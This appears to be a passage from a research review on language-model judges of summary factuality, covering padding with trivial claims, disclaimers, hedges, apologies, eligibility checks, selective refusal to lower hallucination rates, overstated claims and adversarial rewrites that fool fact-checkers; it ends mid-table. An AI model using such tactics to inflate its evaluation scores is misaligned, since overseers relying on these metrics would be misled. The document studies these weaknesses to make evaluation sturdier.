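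The strict rule, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole summary, has the opposite weakness. Padding can't make a summary with two errors pass, but a text with no claims passes because it has none that can fail. A developer who wants to prevent both kinds of manipulation therefore needs the strict rule together with some test of coverage. The resulting score is crude, because a long summary with one error fails just as a worthless one does.

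A vague summary has much the same effect as a disclaimer. "Dunsley council discussed a bridge" has one claim, which the source supports, so its support score is 1. If it conveys one of twelve key facts, its combined score is only 0.15.

### Padding with trivial claims

The jump from 0.80 to 0.90 is a made-up example, but experiments with trained models have produced larger jumps. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied FActScore, a metric that splits a biography into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the percentage supported. Summary metrics that count claims check them against a supplied source instead, but they calculate the score in the same way, so they should have the same weakness.

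Jiang and colleagues wrote two biographies for each of five people, one full of obvious statements and one that repeated easy facts in different words. The repetitive ones also listed alternatives where a fact was uncertain. They used these biographies as examples to generate more, then trained Mistral 7B (a small language model from 2023) and GPT-2 (a much weaker one from 2019) to write in each style.

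| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 can generate few correct facts about most of these people. It still scored 28 points above Mistral's ordinary attempts by writing only statements that are true of nearly anyone with a biography. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact before it can repeat it.

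The gain was much smaller where ordinary answers already scored well, because that left little room for padding to help. On medical questions, a related metric called SAFE, which checks claims against search results, scored Mistral's ordinary answers at 83.4% and its uninformative ones at 83.6%.

Jiang and colleagues ran a further experiment that more closely resembles padding a flawed summary. They took ordinary biographies, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to falsify about half of the supported claims, and then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

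Core, the remedy they propose, selects claims before the metric checks them. It never keeps two claims when one follows from the other, so a fact repeated ten times counts once. It also gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

Here $H$ is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists or is famous, and $P(c \mid H)$ is a model's estimate of the probability of claim $c$ given that list. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core looks for the compatible set of claims with the greatest total weight, and drops claims that follow from the list.

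With Core, biographies with either kind of padding scored no higher than the ordinary ones, and in the experiment with falsified claims, padding no longer raised the scores of the flawed versions above those of the clean ones. For summaries, a developer could add "The document discusses these matters" to the list so that this filler isn't counted.

Core doesn't measure coverage, though. A biography with one informative, correct claim can still score 100%. A disclaimer may have no claims left after filtering, so the evaluator must again decide how to score 0/0. Core also lowered the scores of ordinary text, by 4 points on the biographies and by 12 on the medical questions. Some of that drop may be deserved, since ordinary writing also contains easy claims. But the filter depends on models that estimate probability and entailment, and they can discard an important claim.

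### Hedging the content

A summary with an added hedge still has content to check, unlike one replaced with a disclaimer. Whether the hedge preserves the facts depends on what it applies to.

Adding "I am not certain, but" to the start of "Dunsley council voted to close the old footbridge" comments on the writer's confidence without changing the claim about the vote, which the source still supports. Replacing "voted" with "may have voted" changes the claim itself. The source doesn't strictly contradict this version, since "may have voted" is still true if the council did vote, but a reader would conclude that the outcome was in doubt when the source reports it as settled. A judge could reasonably take off a few points for that, so only the first edit is a fair test of invariance.

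Most of the evidence on hedges comes from question answering. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how judges respond to epistemic markers such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently". In one part, a judge uses a reference answer to decide whether a model answered a question correctly. Each of the 2,000 model answers has a plain version, one with a marker of certainty and one with a marker of doubt. GPT-4o inserted the markers, drawing on the 20 of each kind that language models produce most often, and people then checked the results and made them sound natural.

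For 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, these are the percentages that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Four of the five judges were less likely to accept a correct answer when it expressed doubt, while GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 percentage points, although it was among the strongest models in the test. For correct answers from a different system, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

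Hedges made GPT-4o reject more answers, both correct and incorrect, but did not make it better at telling the two apart. Its accuracy on GPT-4's incorrect answers rose from 82.1% to 88.6% when the answers expressed doubt.

Human annotators were almost equally accurate on the plain answers (87.3%) and the doubtful ones (87.0%). There were nine annotators, three for each version, and each judged 100 answers. The sample is small, but a 19-point drop would have been hard to miss.

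Some of these markers may affect more than tone. One of the printed examples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer, which a strict judge might treat as a partial refusal. The human annotators evidently ignored such openings and judged the answer itself, as the task required, but a developer who wants a summariser to give definite answers could reasonably prefer the stricter reading.

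When judges compared two answers, hedging could outweigh a difference in quality. In EMBER's pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain. That fell to 88.3% when only the correct answer expressed doubt, and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. The rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

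Doubt lowered scores in these results but raised them in the disclaimer result, which may be because the tasks differ. EMBER's question-answering judge has a reference answer, so a reply that left it out would fail. A consistency judge has no list of required content, so it can give a high score to a text that leaves out all the main points of the source. If this explains the difference, hedging a correct summary would tend to lower its consistency score, while replacing it with a disclaimer might still raise it. This prediction has not been tested on summaries.

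### Apologies

Cautious wording raises scores in at least one kind of judging, even when no content is removed. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models as judges of safety. The judges compared two answers to a risky request, such as one for posts promoting a conspiracy theory, and chose the safer answer or declared a tie.

In the simplest test, the two answers were identical except that one began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The harmful text still followed in full, so the right verdict was a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant subtracted the original's win percentage from that of the copy with the apology. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 100 means the judge always preferred the copy with the apology.

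GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and GPT-4o-mini 76. Nine of the 11 judges scored 39 or more. Cohere's Command R Plus scored −2, close to ideal, while the smaller Command R scored −49, strongly preferring the version without the apology. Ending the answer with an offer of further help, which also tends to accompany refusals, had a much weaker effect.

Comparing two copies of the same text is artificial because only the apology distinguishes them, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared answers from different models, adding the apology to every answer from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 12 with GPT-4o-mini. These shifts are far smaller than those in the test with copies, but they could still change the ranking of models of similar quality.

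Apologies usually come with refusals, and refusals are usually safe, so a judge that has learned this association will reward an apology by itself. In question answering, doubt tends to accompany wrong answers, which would explain why judges there tend to penalize it. GPT-4 Turbo fits this pattern only partly. It had the strongest preference for apologies, but it was the only judge in EMBER's question-answering test that was slightly more likely to accept correct answers when they expressed doubt.

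Cautious wording does not consistently help or hurt. Its effect depends on the model and on what the prompt asks for, and neither study tested the consistency of summaries. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed better with human labels were not necessarily less affected by wording. Panels of several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Eligibility checks

Benchmark builders have found practical ways to handle texts that avoid errors by leaving out content. In FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, models answer requests, including requests for summaries, using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a response passes the factuality check only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

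This strict rule has the weakness described above. The prompt selected for two of the three judges lists disclaimers, along with greetings and opinions, among the sentences that need no support. That is sensible for a normal response with a disclaimer at the end, but a response consisting only of a disclaimer would also pass.

A separate eligibility check is meant to catch such responses. Using a different prompt, the same models judge whether the response adequately addresses the user's request, and an ineligible response counts as inaccurate however well the document supports it. In one of the printed examples, the user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the response, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is accurate but gives no reasons.

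The check changed the first leaderboard, even though the responses were not attempts to game it. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

However, the check was not very accurate. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 450 responses. Their published error rates imply a balanced accuracy of 57% to 61%, depending on the judge. Giving every response the same label would score 50%. All three judges did better when they saw the request and the response without the document. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it, because the aim is to remove the worst cases and leave the rest to the factuality check. A bare disclaimer is probably easier to spot than a vague answer, so the check may work better on disclaimers than these figures suggest, but Jacovi and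 colleagues did not report results for disclaimers separately.

The eligibility check remained in use after the judges changed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept it in the second version of the benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge both factuality and eligibility. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning for frontier models, used the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. There too, a response is eligible if any one judge approves it.

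An eligibility check gives a yes or no on whether a response is adequate, and a very thin summary might pass. Cheng and colleagues use a more exact test for another of their benchmarks, which asks questions about images. For each question, people list the facts that a good answer must include. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 67.7%, but did both in only 46.9%. A disclaimer would fail this test because it leaves out the essential facts, although it contradicts nothing.

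This is close to the combination that the arithmetic supports, but it has weaknesses. When Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against human raters, they set the threshold for coverage at half of the essential facts. The judge's coverage percentages had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the raters', which is respectable but far from exact. Someone also has to write the list of facts for every question, which is a lot of work for a large collection of long documents.

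### Answer rates

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material, handles missing content differently. It currently uses more than 7,700 articles and scores the summaries with Vectara's own trained detection model rather than a prompted judge. A summary that scores below 0.5 out of 1 counts as a hallucination.

Vectara instructs models to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if the article is unreadable, irrelevant or lacks enough content. It leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and also reports an answer rate, the percentage of articles the model summarised. This suits a collection where some refusals may be justified. FACTS Grounding counts an inadequate response as a failure, which makes more sense there because people wrote each request to be answerable from the document.

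Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate lets models improve their rate by declining hard articles. Suppose a model summarises 100 articles and hallucinates in ten of them, a rate of 10%. If it refused five of those ten, it would hallucinate in five of 95 summaries, a rate of 5.3%. Its answer rate would be 95%, which just meets the minimum for the chart of the top 25 models that Vectara published with the new design. The cut-off therefore limits this tactic but still lets the model almost halve its rate, if it can tell in advance which articles it will get wrong.

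The answer rate also works only if the software recognises refusals, which is easy when a model uses the fixed sentence. A reply such as "This summary may contain mistakes, and other readings of the events are possible" doesn't match that sentence, and if the software counted it as a summary, the detection model would score it. Ramprasad and Wallace's results for the specialised models suggest that it could score well. Vectara also reports each model's average summary length, which would reveal a model that gave such replies routinely but not one that gave them for a few difficult articles.

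## Rewrites that change the facts or overstate them

A judge that scored every summary at 70 would pass any test of padding, paraphrase or filler, because its score would never change. It would also give 70 to both the flawed and the corrected Dunsley summary. Passing such tests therefore proves little unless the score has also been shown to fall when a fact is changed.

A judge can also catch most flawed summaries simply by rejecting most summaries. Thorat and colleagues published the share of flawed summaries that each judge caught. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their most accurate judge overall, caught only 53.7%. Half of the summaries were flawed, so its accuracy of 73.7% implies that it accepted about 94% of the sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B caught 87.2% of the flawed summaries, but mainly because it rejected most summaries of either kind. By the same arithmetic, it accepted only about 20% of the sound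 ones.

More than 20 models, all now old, rated the same 60 flawed summaries as consistent. Thorat and colleagues read these summaries and found unsupported additions, wrong inferences and slight shifts of meaning.

The size of the penalty also depends on the error. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined two small models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, which rate summaries from 1 to 5. A swapped name or a reversed statement typically lowered the rating to 2 with Themis and 1 with Prometheus. A wrong number, like the one in the Dunsley summary, lowered it only to about 3 with Themis. Vasava and Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating changed, so their results show how large the penalty is when there is one, but not how often an error leaves the rating unchanged.

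### Two numbers for each judge

Chen and colleagues measure both properties for the same judge. They call invariance S and sensitivity R:

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(T_{\text{harmless}}\,x)\right] \qquad R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(T_{\text{changing}}\,x)\right]$$

Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, $T$ is an edit to that text, and $\Pr$ is the probability over the texts and edits in the test.

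The judge that always gives 70 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both average 0.5 even though neither one's verdicts depend on the meaning of the text, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately.

They also prove that neither number limits the other. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that can tell which kind of edit it has received. After a harmless edit, it keeps its verdict with probability $s$. After an edit that changes the meaning, it switches its verdict with probability $r$. The two rules never apply to the same edit, so $s$ and $r$ can each take any value from 0 to 1. No real judge works like this. The proof shows only that a high S doesn't guarantee any particular value of R, and the two could still be correlated among real judges.

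The definition of R has a weakness because it counts any change of verdict. A judge that rated the false version higher would gain as much on R as one that rated it lower.

### Why the cut-off matters

When a judge returns a score, whether its verdict changes depends on the cut-off. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it scores an accurate claim 72 and an overstated version 66. A cut-off of 70 changes the verdict from pass to fail, but with a cut-off of 50 both versions pass and the judge appears not to have detected the overstatement.

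Moving the pass mark to a range where many scores lie will raise R, but it will also lower S, because small random shifts after harmless edits will then push more scores across the mark. Two judges with different pass marks are therefore hard to compare on R alone. The one with the higher R might only have its pass mark where more of its scores lie, and it could be the worse judge at equal S.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by asking every judge for a graded score and applying a range of cut-offs themselves. They then compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90, which they call matched invariance. The match is loose, since S ranged from 0.906 to 0.979 across the judges. A judge at 0.979 might have gained some sensitivity at a cut-off that put S closer to 0.90, but some judges used so few distinct grades that they had few usable cut-offs, and one had only two.

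### Claims that go beyond their evidence

Each test item was a single sentence from scientific writing, paired with its evidence, and the judges graded whether the sentence stayed within that evidence. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third supplied the judges.

Chen and colleagues had human annotators, rather than a model, decide whether an edit made the claim too strong. In an early version, they kept an edit only if a model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits of one kind that had passed the other checks. Each time, its response identified the change but described it as unimportant. A test built from the model's choices would have left out the edits that models tend to overlook.

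Three annotators read all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. They marked which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, and two annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average. The final test kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

Chen and colleagues excluded many of the harmless edits because they made the sentence longer. The model that wrote the edits sometimes added phrases like "as is well known", which is a new assertion. A filter removed most of these, but the annotators still disagreed about explanatory glosses. One annotator usually thought that spelling out what a term referred to made the claim stronger, and the other two almost never did. With both kinds of edit excluded, their S covers only changes to formatting, register and clause order. It doesn't measure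 the effect of padding, which caused much of the trouble in the earlier sections.

These are the results for the seven judges, with R also divided into two kinds of edit that the next part explains:

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
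| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim, compared with 5.5% of harmless edits. Some of the changes after overstated claims must also be noise, so the judges detected slightly fewer of these edits than the 31.9% figure suggests.

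The judges are mostly small, cheap models, and the best of them did six times as well as the worst. A frontier model from late 2026 could do much better than any of them. Chen and colleagues say the study covers four domains but give no separate results for each, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the domain. R is also based on pass-or-fail verdicts. If a judge lowers its score from 95 to 80 and both are passes, the change counts as a miss, although a developer comparing raw scores would see it.

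Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks did not reveal this problem because a judge can match many of the labels without reading for meaning. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and word fragments to guess which of two chatbot answers was labeled as better. The predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time on four public benchmarks, where chance is 50%. On one of these, RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Ramprasad and Wallace's small network similarly predicted factuality labels, though choosing the better of two answers is a much looser task than checking a fact.

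### Scope and strength

A claim can overstate the evidence by covering more cases than the evidence does, which Chen and colleagues call scope, or by covering the same cases with too much confidence, which they call strength.

The table shows their seven edits applied to an invented claim: "The spray may have reduced night-time coughing in some adults with mild asthma who used it daily." The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed in their experiment, averaged over the seven judges.

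| Edit | Kind | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a related area | Scope | "mild asthma" becomes "mild asthma or bronchitis" | 44.5% |
| One observation presented as a general rule | Scope | "may have reduced" becomes "may reduce" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | "adults" becomes "people" | 29.9% |
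| Missing condition | Strength | "who used it daily" disappears | 37.9% |
| Added intensifier | Strength | "reduced" becomes "substantially reduced" | 23.5% |
| Missing hedge | Strength | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 21.0% |

In the Dunsley example, "The bridge will reopen by autumn" has two strength errors, a missing hedge and a missing condition. Writing that the council closes damaged bridges would be a scope error, because it would present one vote as a policy.

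The judges changed their verdict after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges changed their verdict more often after scope edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the gap was only 0.3 points. Resampling the items gave a plausible range of 5 to 19 points. The gap was almost the same, 12.5 points, on the items where all three annotators agreed, so unclear cases don't explain it.

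Edit length doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Scope edits more often lengthened a sentence and strength edits more often shortened it, but the gap remained in both groups, at 0.149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and 0.073 among those that shortened it.

Before running the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 between the two kinds of edit and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The measured gap was only just above 0.10, so the result supports a modest difference.

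The line between strength and scope edits is also debatable. Removing a condition counts as a strength edit, but a claim without "who used it daily" covers more people. Moving that edit to the scope group would widen the gap to about 0.16. Chen and colleagues report that the results fit somewhat better when edits are grouped by whether they change an explicit limit on the claim or a word of degree or likelihood.

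The judges missed nearly four out of five deleted hedges (last row of the table), which may be the most useful result. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent, confident sentence in which nothing looks wrong. A tool that rates overstatement on a single scale, as *RIGOURATE* (2026) does for scientific papers, could perform reasonably on average and still miss most deleted hedges.

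### From single claims to summaries

None of these items is a summary, but summarisers make the same errors. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models, including GPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the ten overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

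(Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for that last result. A demand for accuracy might make a model narrow the scope of its claims while also dropping the hedges that make it sound unsure. Their abstract presents this as a finding, but the body of the paper lists it as a prediction that they have not tested.)

Models also often change how certain a claim sounds. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or simplify clinical notes in which phrases like "possible pneumonia" convey how sure the doctor is. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five of the statements containing such phrases into definite ones. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite scientific and medical sentences, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely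 to raise the certainty as to lower it.

A judge of summaries will therefore meet these errors even when no one is trying to fool it. It could catch them more or less often than the judges Chen and colleagues tested. Those judges assessed one sentence at a time and were asked specifically about overclaiming, whereas a consistency judge is given a whole summary, in which a missing "may" is one word among a hundred, and is asked only whether the facts agree. Both differences make the error harder to catch, but using a stronger model would partly make up for them.

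Whoever writes the prompt also has to decide whether overstatement counts as inconsistency. Chen and colleagues describe their claims as supported both before and after the edit, and treat overstatement as a separate problem. Tang and colleagues count it as an error when a summary drops a "may". If the prompt doesn't mention certainty, a judge could reasonably apply either standard.

### Hearsay stored as fact

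A summary can also present a rumour as fact. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied this in AI systems that save short notes about a conversation for later use. In one example, a user mentions hearing that someone called Alice has been promoted, and the system stores as a fact that she became an administrator on a particular date. A program that later reads the note might then give her access to files she has no right to see.

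Kwon built a tool that uses word lists to look for lost hedges, attributions, negations and conditions, and compared it with a prompted judge. The judge received the conversation and the stored note, and decided whether the note would mislead a later reader. One set of notes phrased hedges and attributions in ways that word lists tend to miss, and the other came from a real system. Recall is the share of misleading notes that a checker caught, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

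| Notes | Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial phrasing (26 of 46 misleading) | Word-list tool | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Real system output (20 of 44 misleading) | Word-list tool | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The judge did very well on the adversarial phrasing but missed 14 of the 20 misleading notes from the real system. Claude Sonnet 5, a larger model, missed half of them.

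The judge's explanations point to a likely cause. When it passed a misleading note, it wrote that the note captured "the core fact" or "preserves the key information". It seems to have checked that the claim about Alice was still there and treated the source's doubt about that claim as a minor detail. Kwon observes that the judge did better when the source expressed doubt in obvious terms, such as "rumor has it". The judge quoted from the source in 89 of the 90 cases, so it hadn't ignored the text.

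The sample has only 20 misleading notes, so a recall of 0.30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Kwon was the only labeller, and a repeat labelling of 40 notes from another part of the study matched the first in only 70% of cases. The question of whether a note would mislead a later reader also covers more than hearsay. When Kwon sorted 20 bad notes from conversations full of hearsay, only 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar, and the other nine were wrong in other ways. Some of the judge's misses may therefore be ordinary factual errors.

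How much harm a lost attribution does also depends on what the text is for. Kwon points out that a news summary may leave out "according to the AP", while a stored note that someone will act on should keep its source. When he tried the word-list tool on 4,800 machine-written summaries, it blocked 37.5% of those that three annotators had all called free of errors, so applying such a strict rule to summaries would cause many false alarms.

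Language models can detect differences in certainty when asked about it. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini two versions of a sentence and asked which one expressed its main finding more confidently. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. Kwon asked a small model only whether a single sentence contained a hedge. The model found 79% of the hedged sentences, while the word list found 62%.

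The model may therefore have missed problems in the real notes more because of the question it was asked than because it lacked the ability, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A practical response is to ask about certainty separately. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether a summary omits the source's hedges or turns a hypothesis into an established fact.

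### Rewrites that remove the error

A test can wrongly record a failure by the judge when rewriting a summary removes its error. Suppose a model rewrites the flawed Dunsley summary so that it mentions "rust damage to its supports" without giving a number. The error is gone, so the judge would be correct to accept the summary, but a test that still labels the summary as flawed will record a failure.

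Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how often this happens in tests of fact-checking systems. They started with 400 false claims and evidence that refuted each one. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrote the claims in five styles. The usual measure counts a rewrite as successful whenever the fact-checker stops calling the claim false. Cen and colleagues also required the rewrite to keep the original false claim.

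In the paper's opening example, a false claim dates a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral 7B's rewrite corrected the year and added an unsupported remark about when the film was shot. The fact-checker no longer rejected the claim, which counts as a success under the usual measure even though the rewrite had removed the original error.

These results from two fact-checkers, one based on Gemma 7B and the other on BERT, show that the effect on the success rates can be very large. Both are models trained for fact-checking, not prompted judges.

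| Style of rewrite | Rewriter | Fact-checker | Usual success rate | Success rate with the false claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out details | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Leaves out details | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| More complex wording | Mistral 7B | BERT | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| More complex wording | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 51.66% |
| Adds unsupported details | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 2.93% | 2.93% |

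In the first row, the fact-checker correctly rejected 375 of the original claims. It stopped rejecting 294 of them after the rewrite, but only one of those 294 rewrites still made the original false claim. The next two rows also show large drops, while the styles in the last two are barely affected. Counting only rewrites that keep the false claim can also reverse a ranking. Mistral 7B seemed far better than GPT-4.1 at fooling the BERT system with complex wording, but GPT-4.1 was more than three times as successful by this count.

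Checking that the rewrite resembles the original doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence can lose its one false detail and still look much the same. When Cen and colleagues discarded rewrites that a standard similarity measure rated as too different, GPT-4.1's rate in the second row fell only from 41.07% to 40.27%.

Their automatic check for whether the false claim survived makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. Going by its published error rates, it accepted 40 rewrites that had lost the claim and rejected 10 that had kept it, so it probably accepts too many overall. The same figures imply that people considered 220 of the 400 rewrites to have changed the claim.

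A follow-up test supports the correction. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had fooled a fact-checker solely because they no longer contained the false claim, and used GPT-4.1 to restore it. Only nine of the repaired versions still fooled the same fact-checker.

Even the corrected rate needs care, because its denominator still includes rewrites that no longer contain the error. Suppose a model rewrites 100 flawed summaries and the judge accepts 40 of the results. A careful reader finds that 35 of the 100 rewrites no longer contain the error, and that the judge accepted 30 of those. The judge was wrong to accept the other ten, which make up 10% of all the rewrites but about 15% of the 65 that still contain the error.

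| Measure | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted rewrite counts as a failure | 40/100 | 40% |
| Only accepted rewrites with the error count, out of all rewrites | 10/100 | 10% |
| Only accepted rewrites with the error count, out of rewrites with the error | 10/65 | 15% |

The usual measure gives 40%. Cen and colleagues' measure would give 10%, which describes how well the rewriting worked. The relevant figure for the judge's reliability is 15%. Similarly, very few of the 375 rewrites kept a false claim, so the single success does not mean that the fact-checker would resist nearly every rewrite that keeps one.

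Planted errors can cause the same problem. If an edit fails to create an error, a judge that correctly keeps its verdict appears to have missed one. In the study by Chen and colleagues, annotators rejected 42 of 288 edits because the edits did not overstate the claim in the intended way. If those edits had been included and the judges had correctly kept their verdicts on them, the average R would have fallen from 0.32 to about 0.27.

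### Altered radiology reports

Errors are even harder to attribute when a test measures a summariser and a judge together. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced terms in the conclusions of 300 radiology reports, for example changing "mild" to "severe". Six models then summarised the original and altered versions for patients. A faithful summary of a report altered in this way should use "severe", as its source now does. GPT-5, acting as the judge, listed the differences it found between the two summaries.

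Paschali and colleagues counted a miss whenever GPT-5's list left out an altered term. For GPT-5-mini, the best summariser, the list left out 8.1% of altered disease terms, 22.3% of terms expressing confidence and 23.7% of anatomical terms. It left out the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases.

The result for confidence terms fits the earlier studies, in which summaries preserved the main fact more often than the degree of certainty. Paschali and colleagues treat all of these as failures of the summariser, but some could have other causes. GPT-5 may have overlooked a difference. The software that searched its list allowed for plurals and similar variants of a term, but it could also have missed a correct entry that used a patient-friendly synonym.

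The study is one of the few to compare a judge with specialists. Two resident radiologists rated 105 of the cases, and Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, the label-averaged score from the first section. GPT-5's agreement with the two radiologists was 0.55 and 0.56, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.53.

On some questions, the radiologists' ratings were too inconsistent to show whether a judge that matches their level of agreement is good or bad. Two people who answered a yes-or-no question at random, each saying yes half the time, would have an agreement score of about 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.50 on whether a summary preserved the report's level of certainty, 0.54 on whether it preserved the facts, and 0.46 on whether it added anything unsupported.

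The ratings of whether a summary reflected the altered terms were more consistent. They used a three-point scale, on which random answers would score about 0.33. The radiologists scored 0.61 against each other, and GPT-5 scored 0.61 and 0.59 against them. For this question, the radiologists had a list of the changed terms. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who agreed about 85% of the time, also had an easier task than reading a whole report, since they compared two nearly identical sentences.

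## True statements that the source does not support

A judge of consistency should mark down a true statement that the source doesn't support, such as the 1911 opening date in the footbridge example. But a language-model judge may accept the statement because it matches the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

Dunsley is invented, so no judge could have learned anything about it. Suppose instead that a news item from November 2011 reads, "The world's population has reached 7 billion, 1 billion more than in 1999." One model summarises it as "The world's population has reached 7 billion." Another updates the figure and writes, "The world's population has passed 8 billion." The second summary is true today and the first is out of date, but only the first is consistent with the source.

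These invented scores show what could happen if the judge's knowledge had a moderate effect:

| Subject of the source | Summary with the source's figure | Summary with a different figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at a village fair | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| World population in 2011 | 85 | 72 | 13 |

The judge still ranks the two population summaries in the right order, but in direct assessment, a developer who accepts any summary scoring above 70 would accept both.

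Updating one figure can also make the rest of a sentence false. "The world's population has passed 8 billion, 1 billion more than in 1999" mixes figures from two dates, and the real increase since 1999 is about 2 billion. A summariser can avoid the problem by keeping the date. "In 2011, the world's population reached 7 billion" is consistent with the source and still true.

### The ConflictBank test

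In the final version of their paper, Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether GPT-4o-mini, the judge that had barely responded to filler, was affected by what it already knew. They used ConflictBank, a dataset of true and deliberately false claims with a passage supporting each one. The paper's list of the four test conditions is garbled, but the comparisons it makes imply this arrangement:

| | Supported summary | Unsupported summary |
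|---|---|---|
| Factual source | True, and agrees with the source | False, and conflicts with the source |
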